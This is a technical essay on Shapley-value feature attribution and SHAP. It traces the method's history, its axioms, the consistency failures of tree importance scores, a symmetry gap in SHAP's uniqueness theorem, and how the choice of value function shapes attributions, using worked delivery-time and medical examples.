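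If rain and rush hour each affect half of all trips, independently, the estimate from the delivery model $f=10+4A+2B+6AB$ has a variance of 20.75. Rain by itself accounts for 12.25 of this, rush hour by itself for 6.25, and their interaction for 2.25. For independent inputs, these variance components are the dividends of the game. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally, giving rain 13.375 and rush hour 7.375.

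The Sobol' indices, the standard measures in this field, treat the interaction differently. The lower index leaves it out and assigns 12.25 to rain, while the upper index includes all of it and assigns 14.5. Owen proved that the Shapley value lies between the two indices when the inputs are independent. Because the indices are comparatively easy to compute, this result gave a practical way to bound the Shapley value.

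Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, call the four axioms "very compelling", but much of their case concerns problems with the alternatives. When inputs depend on each other, the usual generalisation of the variance decomposition requires a condition that fails even for correlated normal variables, and it can give an input negative importance, which ranks it below an input that the function ignores. The Shapley value does not require that condition. As with $R^2$, it also cannot be negative here, because knowing another input never reduces the variance explained.

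### Dividing one prediction

A share of $R^2$ or of variance describes a whole data set or distribution, so it is the same for every delivery, whereas attributions for a single prediction change with the input. In a linear model, if absent features are set to their averages regardless of the present features' values, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. Distance therefore receives zero for a trip of average length and a negative number for a shorter one, even though its share of $R^2$ is 0.38. Acemoglu and colleagues also distinguish the two uses, noting that prediction games are generally not monotonic and that dividing a prediction among features is different from dividing a measure of fit.

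In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) wanted a method that could explain individual predictions from any classifier. Existing general methods hid one feature at a time and recorded how the prediction changed. This approach fails for a model that outputs 1 when at least one of two binary inputs is 1. For the input (1, 1), hiding either value leaves the output at 1, so both appear irrelevant.

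Their first solution, in 2009, was to retrain the classifier on every subset of features and compare the resulting predictions for the same instance, which requires the original training data and the learning algorithm. The 2010 version keeps the trained classifier and averages its output over all possible values of the absent features, weighting each value equally. By 2014, according to Lundberg and Lee, they were averaging over samples from the training data instead. These choices can produce different games.

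In the example with two binary inputs, the average output is 3/4 when both are unknown and 1 when at least one is known to be 1. Each feature alone is therefore worth 1/4, and so is the pair. The pair's dividend is −1/4, because the second feature adds nothing once the first is known. Each feature receives half of this dividend, which leaves it with 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko derived their method from interactions, which are the dividends of the game, rather than from the axioms. They divided each interaction equally among its members, reasoning that it would not exist without all of them. Then they proved that the result is the Shapley value and explained what efficiency, symmetry and dummy mean for an explanation. Efficiency, for example, makes contributions easier to compare across instances and models. They stated additivity but gave no reason for it, although uniqueness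 depends on it. An equal split among the features that are not dummies satisfies the other three axioms and, like the Shapley value, gives 1/8 each in their example. Their case for choosing the Shapley value over that rule therefore rests on their argument for dividing interactions equally.

They also claimed that efficiency, symmetry and dummy together ensure that any effect of the features on the output appears in the contributions. This is too strong, because if rain and rush hour each added 2 minutes alone but nothing when combined, symmetry and efficiency would give both a contribution of zero.

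Most of the paper's experiments measure the method's speed and accuracy. The method avoids going through every subset by sampling random feature orders and random instances, then averaging the change in the output when the feature takes its actual value. In the worst case, about 65,000 samples per feature bring 99% of the estimated contributions within 0.01 of the exact values, however many features there are. In tests on synthetic data, about a thousand were enough for a reasonably low error. The method was too slow for a heart arrhythmia data set with 279 features, where explaining one prediction could take more than an hour.

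The paper has no controlled test with users. It calls usefulness "a more subjective matter" and illustrates it with examples, including a prediction of whether a patient's breast cancer would return. It reports that oncologists found this type of explanation very useful, but gives no details of how this was established.

In 2016, Datta, Sen and Zick introduced Quantitative Input Influence, which has aims beyond feature attribution. Lundberg and Lee note that it includes a nearly identical sampling method, developed independently. This method, too, fills in absent inputs regardless of the values of the present ones.

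### One quantity behind several methods

By 2016 there were also popular attribution methods with no basis in game theory. The workshop paper *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) presented several of them as approximations of "expectation Shapley values". These are the Shapley values of a game in which a coalition's value is the model's expected output given the features in that coalition.

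Their main example was LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the outputs that the original model gives when various features are absent. LIME's user has to decide how much weight each of these outputs receives. Lundberg and Lee found weights that make the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values. For $M$ features, a coalition of size $s$ receives the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}.$$

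The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the linear model must match the base value and the prediction exactly. In the delivery example, the attributions for rain and rush hour must therefore sum to 12. The two single-feature coalitions have equal weight, and their values are 4 and 2. The best fit minimises $(4-\phi_A)^2+(2-\phi_B)^2$ subject to that constraint, so it raises both values by 3, giving attributions of 7 and 5.

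DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks, compares an input with a reference input and passes the difference in output back through the network. Lundberg and Lee interpreted it as computing Shapley values for a linearised version of the network. They described layer-wise relevance propagation as DeepLIFT with a reference of zero for every neuron, and Lipovetsky and Conklin's regression method as a brute-force way to compute the same values. The latter description fits Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2009 method better, because Lipovetsky and Conklin divided $R^2$ rather than a prediction.

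Although all these methods can be described as approximations of one quantity, their results are not always close. In an experiment with a decision tree that used ten features, LIME's usual weights reversed the direction of some estimated effects. Lundberg and Lee took such differences as a reason to change the weights. Citing Young's theorem, they appealed to efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity, and argued that violating any of these could lead to confusing behaviour. They thus used the axioms in a new way, to settle choices in other people's methods that had previously been made by intuition.

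The additive form of the explanation, the uniqueness claim and the regression weights were therefore all in print before the 2017 paper. While preparing that paper, Lundberg and Lee discovered that econometricians had already proposed an equivalent formulation of the regression approach. The 2017 paper introduced the name SHAP, placed six methods in a formally defined class and replaced the 2016 axioms with local accuracy, missingness and consistency. It also added user studies and faster calculations for particular kinds of model. Its conclusion about rival methods was also stronger. If all methods represent absent features in the same way, any method in the class that does not produce Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency.

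## Local accuracy, missingness and consistency

In the 2017 SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee treat any explanation of a prediction as a small model, which they call the explanation model. Its input is a simplified input $z'$, a list of $M$ zeros and ones, where 1 usually means that a feature is present and 0 that it is absent. A function $h_x$, which depends on the input $x$ being explained, turns each list into an input for the original model $f$. The list $x'$ maps back to $x$, so $h_x(x')=x$.

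In the delivery example, $h_x$ can apply the baseline rule with one switch per feature, but there can be far fewer switches than features. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) divides a black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels into four blocks, and switching a block off turns it black. Four switches then control all 65,536 pixel values, so each block gets an attribution and individual pixels do not.

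### One formula, six methods

An additive feature attribution method is one whose explanation model is a linear function of the switches:

$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i.$$

With baseline (0, 0), the Shapley values for the wet rush hour give the formula $10+7z'_A+5z'_B$. It gives the correct 22 minutes when both switches are on, but 17 minutes for a wet trip outside rush hour, where $f$ gives 14. An additive formula like this has no interaction term, so it cannot match all four outputs of the delivery model. An attribution method therefore needs a rule for which outputs to match and how closely.

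Lundberg and Lee place six existing methods in this class. They switch features off in different ways.

| Method | Effect of switching a feature off |
|---|---|
| LIME | A word's count becomes zero, or an image region takes the average of neighbouring pixels |
| DeepLIFT | The feature takes a reference value chosen by the user |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | The feature becomes zero |
| Shapley regression values | The analyst retrains the model without the feature |
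| Shapley sampling values | The output becomes an average over values sampled from the training data |
| Quantitative Input Influence | Nearly the same sampling procedure |

Retraining fits the framework only loosely, since it changes the model as well as the input. SHAP itself uses conditional expectations.

Belonging to the class is a weak condition, because the definition fixes the form of the explanation but not how a method calculates the coefficients. Even a method that gives every feature zero qualifies. "Additive" refers to the sum in the formula, not to the additivity axiom. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) blurs this distinction by describing local accuracy as "known as additivity in game theory", where the property is usually called efficiency.

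### The three properties

Let $f_x(z')$ denote $f(h_x(z'))$, the model's output when only the features switched on in $z'$ are present, and let $z'\setminus i$ denote $z'$ with feature $i$ switched off.

- *Local accuracy.* The explanation model matches the original model at the input in question: $f(x)=g(x')=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i x'_i$.
- *Missingness.* A feature marked absent from that input receives zero: if $x'_i=0$, then $\phi_i=0$.
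- *Consistency.* If a feature's marginal contributions all stay the same or rise when the model changes, its attribution does not fall. Formally, let $m_i(f,z')$ be the amount by which $f_x(z')$ exceeds $f_x(z'\setminus i)$. If $m_i(f',z')\ge m_i(f,z')$ for every $z'$, then $\phi_i(f',x)\ge\phi_i(f,x)$.

According to Lundberg and Lee's Theorem 1, "only one possible explanation model" has the additive form and satisfies all three properties, and its coefficients are the Shapley values. They infer that, for a given $h_x$, "methods not based on Shapley values violate local accuracy and/or consistency". They don't mention missingness here because all six methods already satisfy it.

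The theorem also needs symmetry, as the next section explains, but *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) and Sarpong and Commey still repeat the original version, which has only the three properties.

Lundberg and Lee apply the inference to LIME and DeepLIFT. With its usual settings, LIME does not recover the Shapley values, so they conclude that it must break at least one of the two properties. In the delivery model, LIME can break local accuracy. If it gives all four lists equal weight and applies no complexity penalty, the best-fitting line is $8.5+7z'_A+5z'_B$. The attributions happen to equal the Shapley values, but the explanation model returns 20.5 minutes for the wet rush hour instead of 22. DeepLIFT satisfies local accuracy and missingness, so by the same inference it must violate consistency.

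These conclusions are about methods rather than individual explanations, because consistency, like strong monotonicity, only relates one model to another.

### Matching the properties to the axioms

Van Batenburg connects the properties to game theory by turning the model into a game whose players are the features marked present. The value of a coalition $S$ is $v(S)=f_x(S)-f_x(\emptyset)$.

Local accuracy is the same as efficiency in this game if the base value $\phi_0$ equals $f_x(\emptyset)$, the output with no feature present. Subtracting the base value from both sides of the local accuracy equation leaves the sum of the attributions on one side and the value of the full coalition on the other. Without the condition on $\phi_0$, a method could satisfy all three properties in every model by setting $\phi_0$ to the prediction and every attribution to zero, which would explain nothing. For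 the wet rush hour, the base value would be 22 minutes and both attributions would be zero.

Consistency is Young's strong monotonicity, with model outputs in place of coalition values. Van Batenburg proves the equivalence after narrowing the consistency condition. The original condition covers every list of zeros and ones, including lists that switch on features marked absent from the input. The narrower version leaves out those lists, because absent features are not supposed to matter. If all features are present, the two versions are the same.

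To use Young's theorem, van Batenburg also has to show that models can produce every possible game. He assumes that different lists always lead to different inputs, so a model can give any desired output at each of these inputs and reproduce any game. The assumption usually holds, but it fails under the baseline rule when a feature already has its baseline value. For example, if the trip and the baseline are both dry, switching rain off changes nothing, so rain is a dummy in every model.

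Missingness has no counterpart among the axioms. It assigns zero to a feature that the simplified input marks as absent, whatever the model does with that feature. One example is a word that does not occur in the text, and Van Batenburg gives another, a failed measurement that leaves corrupted data. Missingness is easily mistaken for the dummy axiom, which also assigns zero, but to a feature that is present and contributes nothing, such as the colour of the van.

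Missingness is necessary because local accuracy multiplies each attribution by $x'_i$. If $x'_i=0$, the attribution drops out of the sum and, without missingness, could be any number. When every feature is marked present, missingness does not apply. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* assumes that the model has observed every feature, and restates Theorem 1 with only local accuracy and consistency. In that setting, the zero for the van's colour follows instead from Young's conditions, which imply the dummy axiom but include symmetry.

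A feature whose value is zero is not necessarily missing either. Suppose it rains on half of all trips and, independently, half fall in rush hour. If absent features are averaged over the data, the base value is 14.5 minutes, and a dry trip outside rush hour takes 10. For that trip, rain has a raw value of 0 but its switch is on, and it receives −2.75 minutes because learning that the trip is dry lowers the estimate.

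Later papers define missingness differently. Lundberg and colleagues (2019) require a zero attribution for any feature that never changes $f_x$, which is the dummy axiom. They call this property "trivial" and report that all earlier local methods they know of satisfy it, but it does rule out some attribution rules, such as splitting the total equally among all features. Sarpong and Commey require a zero when a feature's value equals its baseline. Such a feature is a dummy when absent features are set to their baselines, so the requirement then follows from the dummy axiom. It can fail when absent features are averaged over data, because in a non-linear model a feature at its average value may still affect the prediction.

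### Why consistency was persuasive

Most of the rival methods satisfied missingness, and several also satisfied local accuracy. Consistency separated them from SHAP. It rules out a failure that users could recognise without knowing game theory, in which a model comes to rely more on a feature but the feature's importance score falls.

*Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that widely used scores for decision trees fail in this way. A decision tree splits cases on one feature at a time until they reach a leaf, which holds the prediction. Its example, which also appears in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018), uses two trees that predict a score from fever and cough. A quarter of the data falls in each leaf, and every prediction is exactly right.

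| Fever | Cough | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Yes | Yes | 80 | 90 |
| Average | | 20 | 25 |

Model A gives a high score only when fever and cough are both present. Model B is the same except that cough adds 10 to the score, with or without fever. Cough therefore matters more in B, while the effect of fever has not changed. Model A splits on fever first, and model B splits on cough first.

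The Saabas method, a heuristic for explaining single predictions, follows a case down the tree and credits the feature at each split with the resulting change in the average output. For a patient with both symptoms, the average in model A rises from 20 to 40 after the fever split and then to 80 after the cough split, so fever receives 20 and cough receives 40. In model B, the average rises from 25 to 50 after the cough split and then to 90 after the fever split, so cough receives only 25 and fever receives 40.

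Gain, a common measure of a feature's importance across a whole data set, is the total reduction in error from the splits on that feature. In model A, the mean squared error starts at 1,200, falls to 800 after the fever split and reaches zero after the cough splits. In model B, it starts at 1,425, falls to 800 after the cough split and then reaches zero. The gain for cough therefore falls from 800 in model A to 625 in model B. Counting how often the tree splits on a feature gives a similar result.

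| Score for cough | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Saabas | 40 | 25 |
| Gain | 800 | 625 |
| Number of splits | 2 | 1 |
| SHAP value | 30 | 35 |

Each feature's SHAP value is its average contribution over the two orders in which cough and fever can be added. In model A, cough contributes 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes after fever, so its SHAP value is 30. In model B, both contributions are 5 higher, which raises its SHAP value to 35. Fever contributes 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes after cough in both models, so its SHAP value stays at 30.

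This problem affected XGBoost, a popular package for building collections of trees, which used the Saabas method for single predictions, and several packages that used gain by default. The error also tends to favor features lower in the tree. Tree-building algorithms usually split first on the feature that reduces prediction error most, but in these trees the first feature receives less credit than the second. If a high score required three symptoms instead of two, the Saabas credits in a similar tree would be 10, 20 and 40, in order of splitting, although all three symptoms play the same role.

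The inconsistency arises because the Saabas calculation uses a different order in each model. In the 2019 paper, Lundberg and colleagues attribute it instead to the use of a single order rather than an average over all of them. But in this example, a single order gives consistent results if it is the same in both models. Cough would receive 40 in A and 45 in B if fever came first in both, and 20 in A and 25 in B if cough came first in both.

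Averaging over all orders solves the problem because the average doesn't depend on how the tree was built. The 2019 paper proves that Saabas values converge to SHAP values in an infinite collection of random, fully grown trees with yes/no features, because every order then appears equally often. For model B, two trees are enough. If one splits on fever first and the other on cough first, the average Saabas value for cough is 35, which equals its SHAP value. Real collections of trees are finite and their splits are not random, so their average Saabas values are not guaranteed to match SHAP values.

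SHAP is not the only consistent approach. The 2018 paper also counts permutation importance as consistent, a method that shuffles a feature's values across the data and measures how much the error grows. Shuffling cough increases the expected error by 1,600 in model A and 2,050 in model B. But these scores need not sum to any particular total. In model A, the scores for fever and cough sum to 3,200, although the variance of the model's output is only 1,200. Without local accuracy, consistency narrows the choice of attribution method much less.

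### Comparisons that consistency does not cover

Consistency compares a feature's attributions in two models at the same input, and it applies only when all the feature's marginal contributions move in the same direction or stay the same. Suppose a delivery model adds 4 minutes for rain on a quiet day and 10 in rush hour, and a new model adds 6 and 8. One contribution has risen and the other has fallen, so consistency places no restriction on rain's new attribution. With 20 features, the condition covers 524,288 marginal contributions for each feature, and retraining a model is unlikely to move all of them the same way. Testing consistency would have required a search exponential in the number of features, so in their 2019 benchmark Lundberg and colleagues instead recorded whether each method had a theoretical guarantee of it.

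The tree papers make a broader claim. The 2018 paper argues that inconsistency "prevents the meaningful comparison of attribution values across features", and the 2019 paper claims that consistency makes such comparisons meaningful. The 2018 argument is reasonable, since a score that falls when a feature becomes more important is a poor basis for ranking. But the 2019 claim does not follow from the definition of consistency. A rule that adds fever before cough in every model is consistent, yet it gives fever 20 and cough 40 in model A, where the two are interchangeable.

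Ranking two features within a model requires symmetry as well as consistency. In model B, cough contributes 25 alone and fever 20, and each contributes 20 more when the other is present. Cough contributes more in this model than in a copy where the two features swap roles, so by consistency its attribution is at least as high in the original as in the copy. By symmetry, cough's attribution in the copy equals fever's in the original, so cough must rank at least as high as fever in model B.

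This argument works only if one feature contributes at least as much as the other in every comparable situation. Suppose a third feature records roadworks, and rain adds 4 minutes more than rush hour when there are no roadworks but 2 minutes less when there are. The Shapley value then gives rain 1 minute more than rush hour, the average of 4 and −2. Because neither feature is ahead in both situations, their order depends on the weights in the average.

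Consistency also does not constrain how attributions compare between inputs. The properties do not require the same sharing rule at every input, so Van Batenburg's notation allows for a different one at each. A method could add rain first when the van is red and rush hour first when it is blue. In a wet rush hour, rain would then receive 4 minutes for the red van and 10 for the blue one, although the model ignores the van's colour. The attributions would add up correctly for both vans, and the method would be consistent at each input.

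## Why the SHAP uniqueness theorem also needs symmetry

When Lundberg and Lee first claimed uniqueness for their method in 2016, they listed symmetry as an axiom alongside efficiency and monotonicity. In the 2017 SHAP paper they dropped symmetry, describing it as an axiom of Young's that "we show is redundant in this setting". They argue in the supplement that consistency already implies symmetry, but a model with two features is enough to disprove this.

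### Equal features with unequal attributions

The counterexample in van Batenburg's thesis is a rule that adds features in one fixed order and gives each its marginal contribution. Suppose rain alone or rush hour alone adds 1 minute to a delivery estimate, and together they add 3. The two features are interchangeable, so their Shapley values are 1.5 each. If the rule adds rush hour first, it gives rush hour 1 minute and rain 2.

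This rule has all three SHAP properties.

- *Local accuracy.* The attributions are successive steps from the base value to the prediction, so they always sum to the difference between the two.
- *Missingness.* The rule skips any feature marked absent and gives it zero.
- *Consistency.* Rain's attribution is always its contribution when it joins rush hour. If none of rain's contributions falls when the model changes, this one does not fall either. The same argument applies to what rush hour contributes alone.

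The rule breaks symmetry, since rain receives more than rush hour only because it is added second. A rule that adds rain first has the same three properties but swaps the amounts, giving 1 minute to rain and 2 to rush hour.

### The hidden assumption about names

*The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, a web comment by Aaron Fisher, makes the same criticism. Both critics trace the error to the point in the supplement's proof where Lundberg and Lee swap two features.

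In a model with rain and rush hour as features, consistency relates rain's attribution before a change in the model to rain's attribution afterwards, but it doesn't relate rain's attribution to rush hour's. Swapping the two names allows that comparison only if a feature's attribution depends on its role in the model and not on its name, which is what symmetry requires. A rule that always adds rush hour first when computing attributions violates this requirement.

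Fisher calls the hidden assumption anonymity and points out that it is stronger than symmetry. Under anonymity, two features that swap roles must also swap attributions, even if they are not interchangeable. An appendix to van Batenburg's thesis proves that the two conditions are equivalent for any rule that satisfies strong monotonicity.

The wet rush hour example illustrates the proof that symmetry is enough. Rain contributes 4 minutes alone and 10 with rush hour, while rush hour contributes 2 minutes alone and 8 with rain.

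1. Take a second model in which each feature adds 4 minutes alone and the two together add 14. Rain's contributions are again 4 and 10, so by consistency its attribution is the same as in the first model.
2. The features are interchangeable in the second model, so by symmetry rush hour receives this amount too.
3. Now swap the features' roles in the first model. Rush hour contributes 4 alone and 10 when it joins rain, as in the second model, so it still receives the same amount.

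Rush hour now has rain's former role and, as anonymity requires, rain's former attribution. A uniqueness proof therefore has to assume one of the two conditions, but it can be either one.

### Any fixed probabilities will do

Fisher also generalises the counterexample to random-order values, which give each feature its expected marginal contribution under any fixed probabilities for the possible feature orders. The contributions in each order satisfy local accuracy, so their average over orders does too. If a feature's contribution does not fall in any order, its average cannot fall.

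In the 3-minute example, if rush hour comes first with probability $q$, rain receives $1+q$ minutes and rush hour receives $2-q$. Every $q$ from 0 to 1 satisfies the three properties, but only $q=1/2$ satisfies symmetry. The probabilities affect only how the features' joint effect, here 1 minute, is divided, because the last member of a group to arrive receives the group's dividend. In a model without interactions, every order gives the same attributions.

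Fisher left open whether every rule that satisfies the theorem's conditions is a random-order value. Some are not. One such rule calculates the Shapley values, then moves 5 minutes from rain to rush hour whenever both are marked present. The total stays the same, and because the shift is constant, no attribution falls when its Shapley value stays the same or rises. But if the model ignores rain, this rule gives rain −5 minutes, so without symmetry the three properties do not guarantee the dummy axiom.

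The other rule gives rain the smaller of its two marginal contributions and rush hour the larger of its own. For the wet rush hour, these are 4 and 8, which sum to the required 12. The rule satisfies the dummy axiom as well as the three properties, but it is not additive, because the order in which it adds the features depends on the sign of the joint dividend.

*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1988 theorem by Weber that only random-order values satisfy efficiency, linearity, dummy and a form of monotonicity. This form of monotonicity requires that no player receive a negative amount in a game where larger coalitions are never worth less. Young could drop linearity and the dummy axiom only because he kept symmetry.

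### Fever, cough and a swab test

Fisher uses hypothetical figures to illustrate the choice of probabilities. In the example, an analyst estimates the chance that a health-care worker with a fever, no cough and a positive nasal swab has COVID-19.

| What the analyst knows | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| No cough | 5% |
| Fever | 20% |
| Positive swab | 96% |
| No cough, fever | 15% |
| No cough, positive swab | 93% |
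| Fever, positive swab | 99% |
| All three | 98% |

The fever raises the estimate by 10 percentage points if the analyst learns of it first, but by only 3 if they already know only the swab result. Separately, the fever and the swab result add 10 and 86 points, but together they add 89 because they overlap as evidence. Their joint dividend is therefore 89 − 10 − 86 = −7.

The next table divides the 88-point difference between the baseline and the final estimate among the three facts. When the swab's place in the order is fixed, the other two facts are equally likely to come in either order.

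| Orders used | No cough | Fever | Positive swab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swab always first | −2 | 4 | 86 |
| All orders equally likely (Shapley) | −3.3 | 7.2 | 84.2 |
| Swab always last | −5 | 10 | 83 |

Fisher notes that, in practice, staff might rarely take a swab before checking for fever and cough. If so, he argues, equal weights could understate the practical value of those checks, because they add much less once the swab result is known. In this example the understatement is modest, about 3 points for fever, and the swab gets the most credit in every row. In his more extreme example, a physical exam for a broken arm may change a doctor's estimate a great deal before an X-ray but not at all after it. Equal weights would then give the exam only half the credit it would get in the usual order.

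### The corrected theorem

Symmetry in its full form contradicts missingness when some features are marked absent. To adapt van Batenburg's example, suppose rain is present and rush hour is marked absent, and the model would add 1 minute for either alone and 2 for both. Missingness requires rush hour to receive zero. The two features are interchangeable, so symmetry requires rain to receive zero too. But the prediction exceeds the base value by 1 minute, and local accuracy requires rain to receive that minute. Van Batenburg therefore applies symmetry only to present features and compares them only across coalitions of present features. He restricts consistency to the same coalitions.

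The SHAP formula printed in 2017 also gives incorrect attributions when features are absent. It sums only over coalitions of present features, but its weights depend on the total number of features. Suppose there are three features and one is absent. Each of the other two raises the output by 1 on its own, and together they raise it by 2. Each should receive 1, but the printed formula gives each 1/2.

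Fisher also mentions a separate small typo in the same formula, which the authors note in their errata. The printed weights are right for coalitions that don't yet include the feature, but the formula applies them to coalitions that already do. Correcting this alone still gives 1/2 each in the example. The weights must also count only the features that are present.

With these repairs, the theorem is as follows. Let $P$ be the set of features marked present, $p$ their number, and $f_x(S)$ the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. If different coalitions always correspond to different inputs, so that models can produce every game, exactly one attribution rule satisfies local accuracy with base value $f_x(\emptyset)$, missingness, and the restricted forms of symmetry and consistency. It gives absent features zero and each present feature

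$$\phi_i=\sum_{\substack{S\subseteq P\\ i\in S}}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(p-|S|)!}{p!}\,\bigl[f_x(S)-f_x(S\setminus\{i\})\bigr].$$

This is the Shapley value of the game among the present features. Anyone who accepted the Shapley formula because of Young's axioms, including symmetry, can still do so.

Lundberg and Lee's conclusion about rival methods no longer follows, because the fixed-order rule violates neither local accuracy nor consistency. DeepLIFT, which they judged inconsistent on this basis, might violate only symmetry. Showing that it is inconsistent would require an example with two models. The case against LIME is less affected, because LIME violates local accuracy in the delivery model.

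Neither critique is a peer-reviewed publication. Van Batenburg's is a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, and Fisher wrote his web comment after discussions with the SHAP authors. There is no known published correction of the theorem or reply to the critiques. This hardly matters for the counterexample, since anyone can check it by hand. The proof of the corrected theorem is longer and deserves more caution, although most of it translates models into games so that Young's published theorem applies.

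### When orders deserve equal weight

Symmetry now needs its own defence as a premise. The earlier argument, that unequal attributions would suggest a difference between features the model treats the same, is persuasive when the explanation is meant to describe only the model. A model that receives all its inputs at once has no first or last feature, so favouring some feature orders brings in information from outside the model. Fisher accepts equal weights as a reasonable default for debugging, where developers can compare several explanation methods.

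He finds symmetry easier to justify for teams of people. A company can subtract the cost of recruiting each employee from the profit, and then reasonably treat the order of recruitment as arbitrary. But the cost of an X-ray is in dollars and a model's prediction is a probability, so the cost cannot be subtracted from the prediction. Features are often measured in an order that reflects their costs, and giving every order equal weight does not account for that order.

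The right weights depend on the question. A hospital deciding whether to keep fever checks needs to know how much they add at the point when staff make them, and the swab-last figures come closer to measuring this. An engineer studying how the model combines its three inputs has no reason to prefer the swab-last figures.

Lee and colleagues give further reasons to treat features unequally. Causal knowledge may imply that some features precede others, which makes certain orders scientifically meaningless. When Shapley methods assign value to training data, one example may be a copy of another or carry more legal risk. Lee and colleagues' priority-aware Shapley value is a random-order value with two kinds of priority. Precedence rules exclude some orders, and a positive weight $\lambda_i$ for each feature makes some of the remaining orders more likely than others. A higher weight tends to place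 a feature later, where its contribution is measured with more of the other features already included.

The probability of an order $\pi$ is proportional to

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\lambda_{\pi_t}\,|M_t|}{\sum_{k\in M_t}\lambda_k}.$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the feature in position $t$, and $M_t$ is the set of features among the first $t$ that the precedence rules allow to come last among them. Apart from the factor $|M_t|$, this expression is the probability of building the order backwards by choosing each feature from those available with probability proportional to its weight.

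The extra factor keeps the precedence rules from making some permitted orders more likely than others. Suppose the only rule is that the fever check comes before the swab. Three orders are then possible: fever, swab, cough; fever, cough, swab; and cough, fever, swab. With equal weights, building the order backwards puts cough last half the time, and only one order ends with cough, so that order has probability 1/2. The two orders that end with the swab share the other half, so each has probability 1/4. The extra factors multiply the 1/2 by 2 and each 1/4 by 4, which makes all three orders equally likely.

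Lee and colleagues prove that their rule is the only one of a certain form that satisfies their own axioms. Two of these axioms largely state the desired result. One makes each backward choice proportional to the weights, and the other makes all permitted orders equally likely when the weights are equal. Since equal and unequal treatment both have uniqueness theorems, having such a theorem is not a reason to prefer either.

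The weights are also a matter of judgement, so Lee and colleagues recommend "priority sweeping", which means changing one weight while holding the others and the precedence rules fixed. In Fisher's example without precedence rules, if fever, cough and the swab all have weight 1, fever receives its Shapley value of 7.2 points. Raising only the swab's weight to 4 puts the swab last with probability 2/3 and gives fever about 8.9 points. As the swab's weight goes from near zero to very large, fever's attribution rises from 4 points to 10, although the analyst's estimates never change.

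## How the choice of value function limits uniqueness

Someone who accepts symmetry, and so gives every order equal weight, still has to choose a game. The uniqueness theorems fix one division for each game, but a single delivery estimate led to three games, one for each way of handling absent features. Sundararajan and Najmi wrote in their 2020 preprint that such differences make the uniqueness result "meaningless". In the version published that year, they wrote "inapplicable", which is fairer, because the theorem remains true of every game but doesn't determine which game to use.

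### Axioms about the game and axioms about the model

The Shapley axioms concern $v$, but people who read an explanation usually want a guarantee about $f$, for example that a feature the model doesn't use receives zero. Sundararajan and Najmi argue mainly that a property of $f$ need not carry over to $v$. Under conditional expectations, $v$ depends on the data as well as the model, so learning a feature's value can change $v$ even when $f$ ignores that feature.

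Their example has two features and three kinds of case. The first is very rare, and the other two are equally common.

| Frequency | $x$ | $y$ | $f_1=y^2$ | $f_2=x$ | $f_1+f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| About half | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| About half | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The input to explain is (5, 5). The model $f_1$ ignores $x$, and its average output is about 2.5. In the data, $x$ is 5 only when $y$ is also 5, so learning either feature alone raises the expected output to 25. The feature added first receives 22.5 and the other receives nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 11.25, although the model uses only $y$. These attributions still satisfy the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to $v$, and $x$ is not a dummy in that game.

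Their example against linearity uses the same table. If $f_1$ is treated as a model of $y$ alone and $f_2$ as a model of $x$ alone, $y$ receives 22.5 in the first and 0 in the second. In the combined model, the average is 3.5 and the prediction is 30, so $x$ and $y$ receive 13.25 each, whereas linearity would give $y$ 22.5.

This failure occurs only when each separate explanation leaves out the unused feature. If both features are players in both explanations, $y$ receives 11.25 from $f_1$ and 2 from $f_2$, for a total of 13.25. For a fixed set of features and a fixed distribution, conditional expectations are additive, so linearity carries over to the model. The problem arises when someone explains the trees in an ensemble one at a time, using only the features that each tree contains. Sundararajan and Najmi report large failures with two trees of depth two, presumably for this reason.

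Attributions can violate other reasonable expectations about how they should reflect $f$. Suppose $f=100x+y$ and the data contain three equally common cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising $y$ always raises the output, yet the attribution to $y$ falls from about 16.1 at (1, 0) to −7.9 at (1, 1). In these data, $y=0$ occurs only with $x=1$, so a low $y$ is evidence of a high output.

Some failures occur even when the features are independent, in which case the conditional and marginal rules give the same game. Suppose rain and rush hour each add one minute to a trip, and it rains on a quarter of trips while half are in rush hour. For a rainy trip in rush hour, the attribution is 0.75 minutes for rain and 0.5 for rush hour. The two features have the same effect in the model, but rain gets more credit because it is rarer. Now suppose $x$ is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and the model changes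 from $\sqrt{x}+y$ to $x+y$. The new model responds more strongly to $x$ at every point, but at $x=2$ the attribution for $x$ falls from about 0.03 to zero because 2 is the average of $x$. SHAP's consistency property does not rule this out because it concerns contributions in $v$, not the slope of $f$.

Sundararajan and Najmi also tested the conditional rule on records of 442 diabetes patients. They fitted a linear model to predict disease progression over a year from ten features. The fitting method set seven coefficients to zero, leaving only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Across 20 patients, conditional expectations gave non-zero attributions to the seven unused features, while the baseline rule gave them zero.

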